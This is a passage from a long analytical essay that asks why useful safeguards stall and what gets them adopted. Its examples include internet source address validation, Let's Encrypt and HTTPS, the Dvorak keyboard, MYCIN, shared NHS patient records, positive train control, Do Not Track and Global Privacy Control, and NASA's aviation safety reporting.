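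What an organisation measures can indicate its real purpose, because one that cares about a result will usually want to know whether it is getting it. If a hospital counts completed checklists but never sends anyone to watch an operation, we might suspect that completing the form is the real aim. But some results are hard to measure even for an organisation that cares about them. Deaths after surgery are rare enough that a single hospital may need years to notice an improvement, and accidental nuclear wars are rarer still. Refusing to use an easy, reliable measure is therefore much stronger evidence of a different purpose than lacking a difficult one. Meyer and Rowan noticed that the US government mostly evaluated programmes that state and local authorities helped to run, and seldom those entirely under its own control, a pattern that difficulty alone would not produce.

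What an institution cuts, and when, can suggest its real purpose. If a tool costs too much, managers should drop it when money is short, along with other experiments of similar value. If the tool threatens them, they may drop it in a good year, soon after it reveals bad news. The same check would work for an AI company that abandons a safety test just before a launch.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz report only the four markets that senior managers closed or restricted, and we would need to know what happened to the others before treating the four as good evidence for the second pattern. Suppose 50 companies each run a market, ten of the markets forecast trouble for an important project, and managers close four of those ten. If managers also close four of the other 40, bad news has raised the risk of closure from 10% to 40%. If they close 16 of the other 40, the rate is 40% either way and the bad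 news made no difference.

A fairer test of Hanson's theory would compare markets that cost the same but threaten managers to different degrees. A question about a competitor's product costs about as much to run as one about the company's own, but it doesn't embarrass anyone at the company. If cost is the obstacle, managers should be equally unenthusiastic about both, unless one kind of forecast is more useful to them. If Hanson is right, they should welcome questions about competitors and resist those about their own projects. Koch's markets give Hanson some support. About 96% of them concerned outside events such as commodity prices and elections, and they were still running after five years. But Koch also had a keen senior manager in charge and a small, hand-picked group of traders, so the choice of topics may not explain why the markets lasted.

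## Why does a safeguard stall when everyone would gain from it?

A safeguard can also stall among organisations that have no hidden purpose and nothing to fear from it. Suppose ten firms share a network that each could make safer by running a filter. A filter costs its owner $4,000 a year and is worth $1,000 a year to every firm, including the owner. If all ten run filters, each pays $4,000, gets $10,000 in benefits and ends up $6,000 ahead. But a firm that runs the only filter pays $4,000 for a benefit of $1,000, so it loses $3,000. And if the other nine run filters, the tenth gains $9,000 without one and only $6,000 with one.

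A firm does better by 3 without a filter, however many others have one. So nobody adopts one, and all ten firms miss out on the 6. This is a public good problem, in which each party does best by letting the others provide a benefit that all share. American hospitals that share records are in an even worse position, because part of the gain goes to a rival.

Now suppose the firms are considering a warning service whose members tell each other about attacks. Joining also costs 4 a year, but each member gains 1 a year for every other member, and outsiders get nothing. Because of this network effect, a firm should join once more than four others have.

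| Other firms already in | Run a filter | Do without a filter | Join the warning service | Stay out of the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Joining the service is worthwhile only if more than four others have joined. If all ten join, each gains 5 and nobody wants to leave, but nobody wants to join first.

A campaign that persuaded all ten firms to install filters would not last, because each could then gain 3 by switching its filter off. For as long as the network needs protecting, someone would have to impose a fine of more than 3 a year on each firm without a filter, or pay more than 3 a year to each firm with one. The payments would total just over 30 a year. The warning service needs payments only until enough firms have joined. If firms join one at a time and look only at who is already in, the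 first needs a payment of 4, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, or about 10 in all. The fifth breaks even without a payment, and the rest gain by joining.

An initial push is enough to spread a safeguard only when the gain goes to those who adopt it. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* describes 1997 research on Lojack, an anti-theft system for cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, theft fell sharply because dealing in stolen cars had become too risky. But this would not have helped sell more Lojacks, because owners without one were safer too and had less reason to buy it than before.

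### Who bears the harm

Ross Anderson, the computer scientist who had studied clinical systems for the BMA, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives caused at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He expected trouble wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that liability rules caused the difference in fraud. But if money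 had been the obstacle, the banks that spent more should have been safer.

Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian on attacks in which criminals take over many people's computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Someone might be willing to spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but not even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Varian wanted the operators of the networks where the traffic starts to bear the cost of such attacks. The operators could then press their customers to install protection, or supply it themselves.

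### Forged addresses on the internet

Source address validation is a filter that a network operator can run to block data sent under a false address. Data crosses the internet in packets, each labelled with a sender's address, and a sender can easily write in someone else's. An attacker can send small requests to many servers under a victim's address, and the servers then send much larger replies to the victim. The operator of the attacker's network knows which addresses it has given its customers, so it can set its routers to drop any outgoing packet with a different one. Once a forged packet has left that network, other networks can hardly trace it.

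Internet engineers have recommended this filter since 2000. It does nothing to protect the network that installs it, which can still receive forged packets from other networks. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a misalignment of incentives, since the operator pays for the filter and the rest of the internet benefits. In the invented example, the operator's own share of the benefit would be close to 0 instead of 1.

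Outsiders can't check whether a network filters its outgoing packets, so the Spoofer project, run by the research centre CAIDA in San Diego, relies on volunteers whose computers send forged packets to its servers. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) compares the results for the year to August 2019 with those for one week in May 2006. The last column comes from counts in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* for the year to November 2026.

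| Share that let forged packets out | 2006 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with at least one gap, IPv4 | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Blocks of addresses, IPv4 | 18.3% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Networks with at least one gap, IPv6 | – | 32.1% | 29.0% |
| Blocks of addresses, IPv6 | – | 12.3% | 16.9% |

IPv4 is the older system of internet addresses, and IPv6 is the newer one. The IPv4 rows leave out computers behind routers that rewrite the sender's address, as most home routers do, because those routers stop most forgeries whatever the operator does. With those computers included, 25.2% of IPv4 networks had a gap in 2019 and 21.6% had one in 2026.

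Volunteers don't test the same networks every year, so a change of a few points proves little, and the rows don't all move in the same direction. But more than 25 years after the recommendation, roughly one in four tested networks still has a gap.

Attempts to close the gaps have mostly relied on persuasion. Between 2016 and 2018 the project sent 1,877 private emails to operators whose networks had failed the test, but repairs did not rise after bursts of emails or slow when the emails stopped. In April 2018 it also began to publish monthly lists of failing networks on operators' mailing lists. Repairs then rose from about 11 a month to 21. The share of failing networks that fixed a gap rose from 16% in the year before the lists to 24% in the year after in the United States, and from 21% to 31% in Brazil. Brazil was also running a training programme for operators, and Luckie and colleagues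 had no comparison group, so the lists may not account for all of the increase. Despite the repairs, they found about 13 times as many unrepaired blocks of addresses as repaired ones. The lists still appear, and CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) names six networks in the United States and Canada that seemed to have improved that month.

A voluntary pledge did no better. By August 2019, 159 organisations had publicly committed to the filter under an Internet Society scheme. Only 11% of their networks let forged packets out in tests that members had probably run themselves, but 25% did in tests more likely to have been run by visitors, compared with 22% of networks in general. The US National Science Foundation mentioned the filter in its calls for grant applications and encouraged universities to run the test. Of the 22 universities that won grants, only four ran it while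 applications were open. This was a very mild condition, and a funder that refused to pay universities without the filter might have got a different result.

These results fit the example of the ten firms, but another finding by Luckie and colleagues does not. An operator can also filter incoming packets that falsely claim to come from inside its own network. This filter protects the operator itself, yet 67% of IPv4 networks lacked it somewhere, far more than lacked the outgoing one. Many operators evidently neglect filters even when they themselves would benefit, perhaps because they don't know about the danger or have no time to deal with it.

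Incentives still seem to matter somewhat. The private emails had no visible effect on outgoing filters but may have worked for incoming ones, since repairs to those fell to one per month once the emails stopped. This evidence is weak, because the repairs picked up again the next April for reasons unconnected with the project.

The outgoing filter is also harder to maintain than its simplicity suggests. In a 2017 survey, 84 operators confirmed that they lacked the knowledge and time to keep it accurate. If a customer connects through two providers, a badly set filter can drop genuine traffic. Still, Comcast and AT&T have managed it throughout their networks, which are among the largest and most complex. Of 438 networks with a single provider, which could have filtered their traffic safely, 21.5% had a gap.

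Luckie and colleagues concluded that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks was for equipment makers to switch the filter on by default. An operator who did nothing would then be filtering, and switching the filter off would take knowledge and effort. A default would also deal with cases where filtering starts and then lapses. For example, the temporary wireless networks at internet engineers' own conferences often lack the filter. The operator switches it on after a private email, then leaves it off at another meeting a few months later.

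Makers have little reason to change the default, but a large buyer could require them to. According to an anecdote the researchers heard, the US government nearly required its cloud suppliers to adopt the filter, then dropped the idea when the suppliers called it "too hard to implement". Many cloud companies also sell protection against the attacks that the filter would prevent.

### How the web became encrypted

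Website owners once had a similar reason not to adopt HTTPS, which Netscape introduced in the mid-1990s. It encrypts what passes between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or alter it. Banks and shops needed it for passwords and payments, but the owner of a recipe site would have paid mainly to protect visitors, who rarely noticed whether a site used HTTPS.

To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from an authority that browsers trust. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for one in 2015. An administrator often took over an hour to install the certificate and had to repeat the work when it expired. One authority had given free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011 without greatly increasing the use of HTTPS, which suggests that price was not the only obstacle.

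Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's server obtains and renews them automatically. Its head, Josh Aas, told eWeek that about 39.5% of page loads were encrypted when it opened, and by August 2016 the figure was about 46%. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's own figures for its Chrome browser, which rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the type of computer, to 95–99% around 2020.

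Free certificates don't explain the whole rise in encryption. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 sites that stayed popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without encryption fell from about 62,000 to 20,000, while Let's Encrypt went from serving none of the sites to serving 30,000. That gain is almost three-quarters the size of the fall, but some of those sites would presumably have bought certificates if there were no free ones, and others had switched from a paid authority. Aas and his co-authors include the founders of Let's Encrypt, who naturally emphasize its role.

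Meanwhile, Chrome, Firefox and other browsers began to mark unencrypted sites as insecure, which might put visitors off. The example of the ten firms shows how cheaper certificates and warnings could work together. If the cost of a safeguard falls from 4 to 2, a firm still loses 1 by adopting it. If the cost stays at 4 but a firm without the safeguard loses 2 because a warning drives customers away, adopting still leaves the firm worse off by 1. If both happen, a firm gains 1 by adopting, even if no other firm does. Certificates became free and warnings spread during the same few years, so we cannot separate their effects on the real web.

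Somebody still has to pay for the free certificates, just as somebody would have to keep paying the ten firms. But automation made the certificates cheap to issue. The organisation behind Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018, and by the following January it had issued certificates for 223 million domain names. Sponsors could cover that cost, so no tax or law was needed.

Let's Encrypt also avoided the problem of the warning service that nobody wants to join first. It got an existing authority to vouch for its certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the start and even the first site to install one benefited. Anderson and Moore note that individual firms adopted two older security protocols, SSH and IPsec, without waiting for others because the protocols were useful inside a single firm. Companies likewise first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. DANE,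 a rival technology published in 2012, would have let sites prove their identity without buying a certificate. But sites couldn't benefit until browsers supported it, and browser makers had no reason to support it while no sites used it. By 2019 no major browser supported it, and hardly any sites had adopted it.

In October 2026 Chrome went further and began asking users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Google could hardly have done this in 2015, when the prompt would have appeared on more than half of all pages and people would have learned to click through it. Now nearly 95% of desktop users don't see the prompt in a given week, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

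Google wanted the prompt because progress had stalled again. Some of the remaining unencrypted pages belong to home routers and office networks, which cannot easily get certificates. But Thompson and colleagues say that many of the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic would not find it especially hard to switch. Switching had "not received attention", much like the filters that would have protected operators' own networks.

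A website can ignore a browser's request not to track visitors unless a law gives the request force, but it cannot stop the browser from warning them about an unencrypted connection, which the browser can detect immediately. By contrast, the recipient of a forged packet cannot tell which network let it out, so nobody can warn customers away from that network or bill it for the damage. A regulator, insurer or large customer that wanted to require source address validation would first need proof from inside each network. The Spoofer test can supply that proof, but only if the operator agrees to run it or a volunteer runs it from inside the network.

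## Was the problem really solved?

Nobody disputes that source address validation blocks forged packets, but few neglected inventions have such a clear record. The claim that a problem is "solved but not adopted" usually comes from the person who solved it, and the people who turned the solution down seldom publish their reasons. An inventor tests a product on the job it was designed for, while a buyer also has to consider the hours it takes and the work it disrupts. An inventor's story of a good idea blocked by selfish people may therefore describe a product that did not meet the need. That would explain the rejection without turf, bad incentives or a hidden purpose.

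### The better keyboard

Typewriter makers settled on the standard English keyboard, QWERTY, in the 1870s. In 1936 August Dvorak, an educational psychologist, patented a layout that put the most common letters under the typist's resting fingers, but hardly anyone switched. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David blamed a network effect. Typists learned the layout offices had, and offices bought the layout typists knew, so QWERTY's early lead became permanent. David cited wartime experiments by the US Navy, which found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

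Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy's report for *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout had improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 who took extra training on QWERTY had improved only from 29 to 37. But for the QWERTY group alone, the Navy averaged several tests at the start and several at the end, which hides some of the improvement. The report did not explain how the Navy had chosen the typists. Dvorak, who stood to gain from his patent, was the Navy's expert on time-and-motion studies.

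A government study by Earle Strong in 1956 was better controlled. Ten typists needed about a month of practice on the Dvorak layout, four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists, who improved faster. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias in turn.

Liebowitz and Margolis did not show that QWERTY is the best possible layout, and some of the later studies they cite put Dvorak 2% to 6% ahead. But if a typist loses the equivalent of 50 hours' work while relearning and then types 4% faster, she needs 1,250 hours of typing to make up the loss. Many people would sensibly choose not to switch. David had explained why the world kept an inferior keyboard, but the evidence that it was much inferior was poor.

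### MYCIN

The evidence for MYCIN was much better. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built the program in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics for severe infections. The doctor answered questions about the patient, and the program applied several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. It recommended drugs and doses, and could show which rules it had used.

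*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists from outside Stanford each judged MYCIN's recommendations, those of eight people at Stanford, and the treatment each patient had received. The specialists didn't know that any of these came from a computer. With ten cases and eight judges, each prescriber could get at most 80 ratings of "acceptable".

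| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Five Stanford specialists | 50, 48, 46, 44 and 34 | 42.5–62.5% |
| Trainee specialist in infectious diseases | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN's lead of two ratings over the best specialist was too small to be meaningful, but the system clearly matched the specialists. Even so, no ward ever used it routinely.

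A consultation with MYCIN could take half an hour. The program had no link to the hospital's records or laboratory, so the doctor had to type in everything it needed. It ran on a large shared research computer that few hospitals could have afforded, and it covered only a few kinds of infection, mainly of the blood and the membranes around the brain. Lawyers and doctors wondered who would be liable if a patient died after a doctor followed or ignored its advice.

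Fear of liability might have kept even a convenient program off the wards, but the other objections were to the program itself. The 1979 trial started from written case summaries, so it tested only whether MYCIN could choose drugs once somebody had gathered the facts. On a ward, collecting the facts and typing them in was most of the work.

A hospital in Salt Lake City later introduced a program that used its computerised records to suggest antibiotics to intensive care doctors. Evans, Pestotnik and colleagues (1998), in *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents*, compared the year after its introduction with the two years before. Prescriptions that did not suit the infecting bacteria fell from about 18 per 100 patients to 2. The study was only a before-and-after comparison at one hospital with an unusually advanced record system. Still, doctors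 there did accept a computer's advice on antibiotics when they did not have to spend half an hour typing in information first.

### Do shared records improve care?

Bangla Mirror's *MPs to debate NHS single patient record after data concerns* (2026) mentions a surgeon who cancelled a kidney transplant because he could not see the patient's GP record over a weekend. Cases like this explain the appeal of shared medical records, but they don't show how often a missing record affects care or whether a national system would supply the right information in time.

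Bowden and Coiera (2017), in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, looked for evidence on emergency and other unplanned care. They found 22 studies published by the end of 2014, several on systems that served millions of people. None was a controlled trial or analysed the costs and benefits of a whole system. They concluded that the evidence of benefit was weak, "largely because it has not been sought".

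They also wrote that none of the studies had measured the quality or safety of care, which is a little too harsh, since their own table lists several that claimed fewer admissions or readmissions. One American emergency department ordered 52% fewer laboratory tests and 36% fewer scans and X-rays when staff consulted shared data, but nobody checked whether patients had needed the tests that were skipped. In Scotland, researchers ruled out a randomised trial as unethical. But withholding the record from some patients is unethical only if we already know that it helps.

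In Norway, every citizen has had a national summary record since 2017. Dyb and Warth (2018), in *The Norwegian National Summary Care Record*, report interviews with 25 doctors in Trondheim, the city that had used it longest. The doctors mostly used one of its six functions, the list of medicines, which updated automatically from pharmacies and electronic prescriptions. They had little faith in the section for allergies and other critical information, because doctors had to fill it in by hand. A red icon meant that somebody had filled it in, but a blue icon could mean either that the patient had no allergies or that nobody had entered them, so an emergency doctor could learn almost nothing from it.

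None of the 25 doctors interviewed could recall the red icon helping to save a life. Each GP had entered critical information for only one or two patients. This resembles the problem Grudin described, since GPs would have entered the information mainly for the benefit of emergency doctors. Emergency doctors opened the record when they saw a red icon, which suggests that they were willing to use it, but red icons were extremely rare. The doctors had volunteered for the interviews, so they were probably more interested in the record than most of their colleagues.

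The best English evidence is more encouraging. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* (Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2023) studied about 135 hospital trusts as they became able to see local GP records. In 2015, 2017 and 2019, the share of emergency patients waiting beyond the national four-hour limit was about 3 percentage points lower at trusts that could see these records, after adjustment for differences such as staffing and bed occupancy. Patients at these trusts also rated their emergency care slightly better.

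Well-run trusts may have been quicker to buy the technology. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues compared each of 15 trusts that gained access during 2016 with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of trusts without access whose earlier figures matched its own. After a year, the 15 trusts had 2.3 points fewer long waits than their controls. The same calculation on trusts where nothing had changed gave a false improvement of 0.8 points, so the real effect may be nearer 1.5. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The result was somewhat stronger after 18 months among the 11 trusts that said their systems had actually become better at sharing data.

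Zhang and colleagues found no link with deaths or reported safety incidents. Hospital death rates depend on so many things that a modest benefit could easily go undetected. Or perhaps seeing the GP's record mostly saves time, which would be a real gain but a smaller one than politicians usually promise.

One American study did find fewer deaths. *The Impact of Health Information Exchange on In-Hospital and Postdischarge Mortality* (Turbow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) followed Medicare patients with Alzheimer's disease who returned to hospital within 30 days. Those who went to a different hospital that shared an exchange with the first had 39% lower odds of dying in hospital than those who went back to the first. This is odd, because the first hospital already had the whole record. If information were what saved lives, the two groups should have done about equally well.

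A more useful comparison is with patients whose two hospitals belonged to different exchanges. Of these patients, 6.2% died in hospital, compared with 4.8% of those whose hospitals shared an exchange. But the shared-exchange group had only 601 readmissions, 29 of which ended in death. At a rate of 6.2%, 37 would have, so the difference is eight deaths, before any adjustment for how ill the patients were.

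Reviews of electronic records, shared or not, are no more decisive. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* found a clear fall in deaths in 23 of 54 results, no clear change in 29 and a rise in two.

The government forecasts small benefits from the single patient record. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Estimated impact of the introduction of the single patient record* (2026) predicts 20,000 fewer emergency department visits a year. To estimate half of that reduction, officials multiplied 28 million visits by a 5.7% rate of diagnostic error, then assumed that complete records would prevent 5% of the errors. They multiplied the result by 30% for confidence and by 50% for the programme's share of the credit, which gave about 12,000, and rounded this down to 10,000. Only the first two figures are measurements, and the second comes from a review of studies done elsewhere.

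Even if the forecast is right, 20,000 visits is less than 0.1% of the total. The 500,000 hours of clinical time the department hopes to save is just over three hours a year for each doctor. The department calls these "illustrative estimates, not based on detailed analysis", but it did cut its original figures by about 60% to allow for uncertainty. Preventing drug errors may be worth more. BMJ Group's *Avoiding 16,000 patient harms and saving 20+ lives and £millions* describes a model in which a shared prescription record would save more than 20 lives a year, though this also rests on an assumption, that the record would halve errors when patients move between services.

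The evidence suggests that shared medical records speed up emergency care and, less firmly, that they reduce drug errors. It does not show that England's GPs and hospitals could have saved thousands of lives by adopting them.

### The London Care Record

A system can also work exactly as its designers intended and still harm some of the people it is meant to serve. The London Care Record shows staff a patient's information from GPs, hospitals, social care and mental health trusts. More than 100,000 staff use it each month, according to OneLondon's *Mental Health Act patient information now available in the London Care Record* (2025).

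UA.News' *UK regulator investigates access to psychotherapy records* summarises the case of a woman whom the Guardian called Rosanna in a 2026 report. While visiting her GP, she saw her psychotherapist's detailed notes on the screen, including material about grief and trauma. The South London and Maudsley trust, where she was having therapy for bipolar disorder, had uploaded them to a system that up to 140,000 staff could open. She learned that staff outside the trust had viewed her records. She stopped the therapy, and said this left her without specialist support while she was seriously ill and after a parent had died.

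The trust said it had not shared intimate details of the sessions, but it had told Rosanna that the "key content of the session" was uploaded automatically. Its chief medical officer, Derek Tracy, said clinicians could restrict notes to local teams or black out parts of them. A health minister, James Frith, told an MP that patients give implied consent to sharing for direct care. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation.

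Rosanna is only one patient, and some of the outsiders who opened her records may have been treating her. An emergency doctor may urgently need to know what medication a psychiatric patient takes, or what helped in the last crisis. But that doctor rarely needs a therapist's notes on grief, and a trust can leave them out. Tavistock and Portman NHS FT, another London mental health trust, lists its psychotherapy service among those that don't share information through the exchange for north central London.

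Patients also could not have been expected to give implied consent to something they did not know about. Years earlier, a study for OneLondon, which runs the record, had found that people wanted to know exactly what would be shared and considered mental health data among the most sensitive (Healthcare IT News, *Londoners are suspicious of sharing information outside the NHS, study finds*).

The main protection against misuse is the audit trail, a record of who looked at what and when. King's College Hospital tells patients that access to their information is "fully auditable". The record deters snooping only if somebody checks it. LBC's *NHS records more than 3,000 incidents of staff snooping in patient records* reports 3,029 cases of improper access at 79 English trusts over five years, or about eight per trust per year. Snooping may be rare, or trusts may seldom catch it. The logs do sometimes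 work. For example, Nottingham's hospitals dismissed 11 staff for opening the records of three people killed in an attack.

In the Lords speech quoted by Liberal England, Tim Clement-Jones warned that patients still had no date for seeing their own access logs. He also said that the regulator had needed to establish who the London record's data controller was, and that the record's architects were advising on the national one. If he is right, patients who object to the single patient record have identified a fault that its designers could still repair, and it would be a mistake to call their objections resistance to change.

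### Automatic brakes for trains

Positive train control works, but it had strong opponents. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and receives speed limits and signals by radio. If the driver is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast, the computer warns him and, if he does not respond, applies the brakes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, had called for this kind of automatic protection since 1969, but railways mostly declined to install it.

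On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Within five weeks, Congress ordered railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous gases.

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, had to write the detailed rule. In January 2010, it published its estimates of the rule's costs and benefits over 20 years, discounting later years at two different rates.

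| Discount rate | Estimated cost | Estimated safety benefit | Cost per $1 of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | $9.55 billion | $440 million | about $22 |
| 3% a year | $13.21 billion | $674 million | about $20 |

To pay for itself, the system would thus have had to prevent at least 20 times as much harm as the regulator expected. It does little to prevent collisions at road crossings, which kill more than 200 Americans in most years, so the same money could probably have saved more lives there. Supporters replied that the system might let railways run trains closer together and save fuel. These gains were uncertain, and the railways that stood to benefit did not seem to expect them.

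The railways missed the deadline. Each had to equip thousands of miles of track, and because locomotives often run on other companies' lines, all the systems had to work together. In October 2015, as railways threatened to suspend services, Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that met certain conditions. They finished in December 2020.

In the meantime, a train in Philadelphia took a 50 mph curve at 106 mph in May 2015, killing eight passengers. In December 2017 another took a 30 mph curve in Washington State at about 78 mph, killing three. Investigators said that positive train control would have prevented both crashes. Politicians did not try to make the hard case to bereaved families that the system was not worth the money. But the deaths do not make the regulator's calculation wrong, because it already assumed that the system would prevent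 accidents like these.

The railways had an obvious financial motive for opposing the mandate, but by the regulator's figures they were right that it was poor value. The system was eventually installed on 57,536 miles of track, but this doesn't show that it was worth the money, because the law required it.

### Defective or obstructed?

A few questions help to tell a solution that people are obstructing from one that is not good enough:

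1. Who measured the benefit, and would a sceptic have measured it the same way? The case for Dvorak's keyboard rested largely on a trial by an organisation that employed its inventor.
2. Did the test include all the work that users would have to do? If it began after somebody had already collected and typed in the data, as MYCIN's did, it may have left out the hardest part.
3. Do people with nothing to lose use it? Emergency doctors in Norway had no turf to defend, yet they mostly used only the list of medicines. When only those who would lose power or money stay away, obstruction is more likely.
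4. What happens when somebody fixes the fault that the objectors name? If they find another, as the controllers at the Athens plant did, they may be hiding their real reason, although a bad product can have many faults.
5. Would everyone together gain more than they spend? If so, and the party that has to pay refuses, the trouble lies in who pays. If the total cost is greater than the total benefit, as the regulator estimated for positive train control, is there any reason to want the solution adopted at all?

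## What has turned a stalled solution into an adopted one?

If a stalled solution spreads after somebody improves it, the old version may just not have been good enough. The effect of laws and organisations is easier to see in cases where they changed and the technology hardly did. Two cases that come close are a privacy signal that browsers send to websites and the system American pilots use to report mistakes.

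### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that, when switched on, added a short line to every page request to signal to the website and any advertisers on it that the user did not want to be tracked from site to site. Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, works in almost the same way, but its line is a request not to sell the user's data or share it for advertising. Neither signal blocks anything, so each has an effect only if the site's owner acts on it.

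Browser makers took up Do Not Track quickly. Microsoft and Apple added it in spring 2011 and Google in November 2012, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group to settle the details. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) gives the group's goal as a simple, machine-readable way for users to express a preference. Providing the signal was easy, but the group's members could not agree on what a site had to stop doing when it received one.

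Advertisers had little reason to honour it, because a company that did so would have earned less from those users while competitors that ignored the signal kept their income. In July 2013 the working group rejected a proposal from the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), the proposal would have limited how companies kept the addresses of pages a user had visited, but let them keep recording her presumed interests, such as travel. The alliance left the group two months later, saying in a letter printed by AdExchanger that it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution.

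Most advertisers ignored the signal even when it came from Firefox, where users had to switch it on themselves. Their one good argument applied only to Internet Explorer. Microsoft decided in 2012 that the browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers replied that a default setting did not express the user's choice.

A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but a site could comply by writing in its privacy policy that it did not respond. W3C closed its working group on Do Not Track in January 2019 because few had adopted the standard and there was no sign that more would. An essay from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had suggested that companies might change their minds if more people blocked advertisements or if regulators enforced the right to opt out.

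The second has now happened in California. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, lets residents tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal data, and businesses must treat Global Privacy Control as such a request. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022, according to *US CCPA*, a blog post by UniConsent, which sells consent software. The state's privacy agency fined PlayOn, a youth sports company, $1.10 million. White & Case explains that PlayOn had not set up its websites to recognise such signals.

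In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, then the largest penalty under the act. Barnes & Thornburg reports that the state accused Disney of recognising the same customer across her devices when it targeted advertisements at her, but not when she opted out. WilmerHale adds that when customers opted out through Disney's web form, the company allegedly stopped only its own advertising and kept sharing their data with other advertising companies. Disney settled, so these remain allegations.

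The fines are small. Disney takes in more than $90 billion a year, so its $2.75 million fine equals about 15 minutes of revenue. California's two privacy enforcers announced a total of just over $4.22 million in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). A company that weighed only the fine against its advertising income might still ignore the signal, but it would risk bad publicity and a second, larger case. Cooley (2026) lists the signal among the attorney general's main enforcement priorities.

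The newer signal differs from Do Not Track in clarity as well as legal force. Nobody had managed to define "tracking", while California's statute defines selling and sharing, so companies have less room to argue about what the newer signal means. A Berlin court's 2023 ruling is a cleaner test of the law's effect because it concerned Do Not Track itself, which advertisers had disregarded for a decade. The court held that the signal counted as a valid objection under European data protection law, and barred LinkedIn from telling users that it ignored the signal.

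We do not know how many sites obey Global Privacy Control. Users can't see whether a company has sold their data, and enforcement cases cover only the companies that got caught. Complying has also been cheap so far. Firefox and Brave include the signal, but users of Chrome and Safari have to install an extension, and UniConsent says that few visitors to most websites send it. Suppose honouring the signal halves the advertising income from each visitor who sends it. If 3% of visitors send it, the site loses 1.5% of its advertising income. If 60% did, the site would lose 30% and have much more reason to resist. From January 2027 another California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out setting, which may put more strain on companies' willingness to comply.

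### Aviation reports that the regulator does not receive

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed them to do. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. They told their company, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, started its own reporting scheme in 1975 and offered some immunity to people who used it. Pilots were wary of describing their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then turned to NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it, and NASA holds the reports and decides who sees what.

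Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all send reports. NASA's staff read each one, remove the details that would identify anyone, and pass on warnings to the FAA and the industry. The reporter gets back a dated slip as proof. If the FAA later learns of the incident from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets certain conditions:

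- She broke the rule by accident, not deliberately.
- The incident did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent her report within ten days.

Without the promise of immunity, a pilot would spend half an hour on a form that mostly helps other pilots. Immunity gives her something in return, which is the remedy Grudin proposed for group software. But the FAA's own scheme had already offered immunity, so the main change in 1976 was which organization handled the reports.

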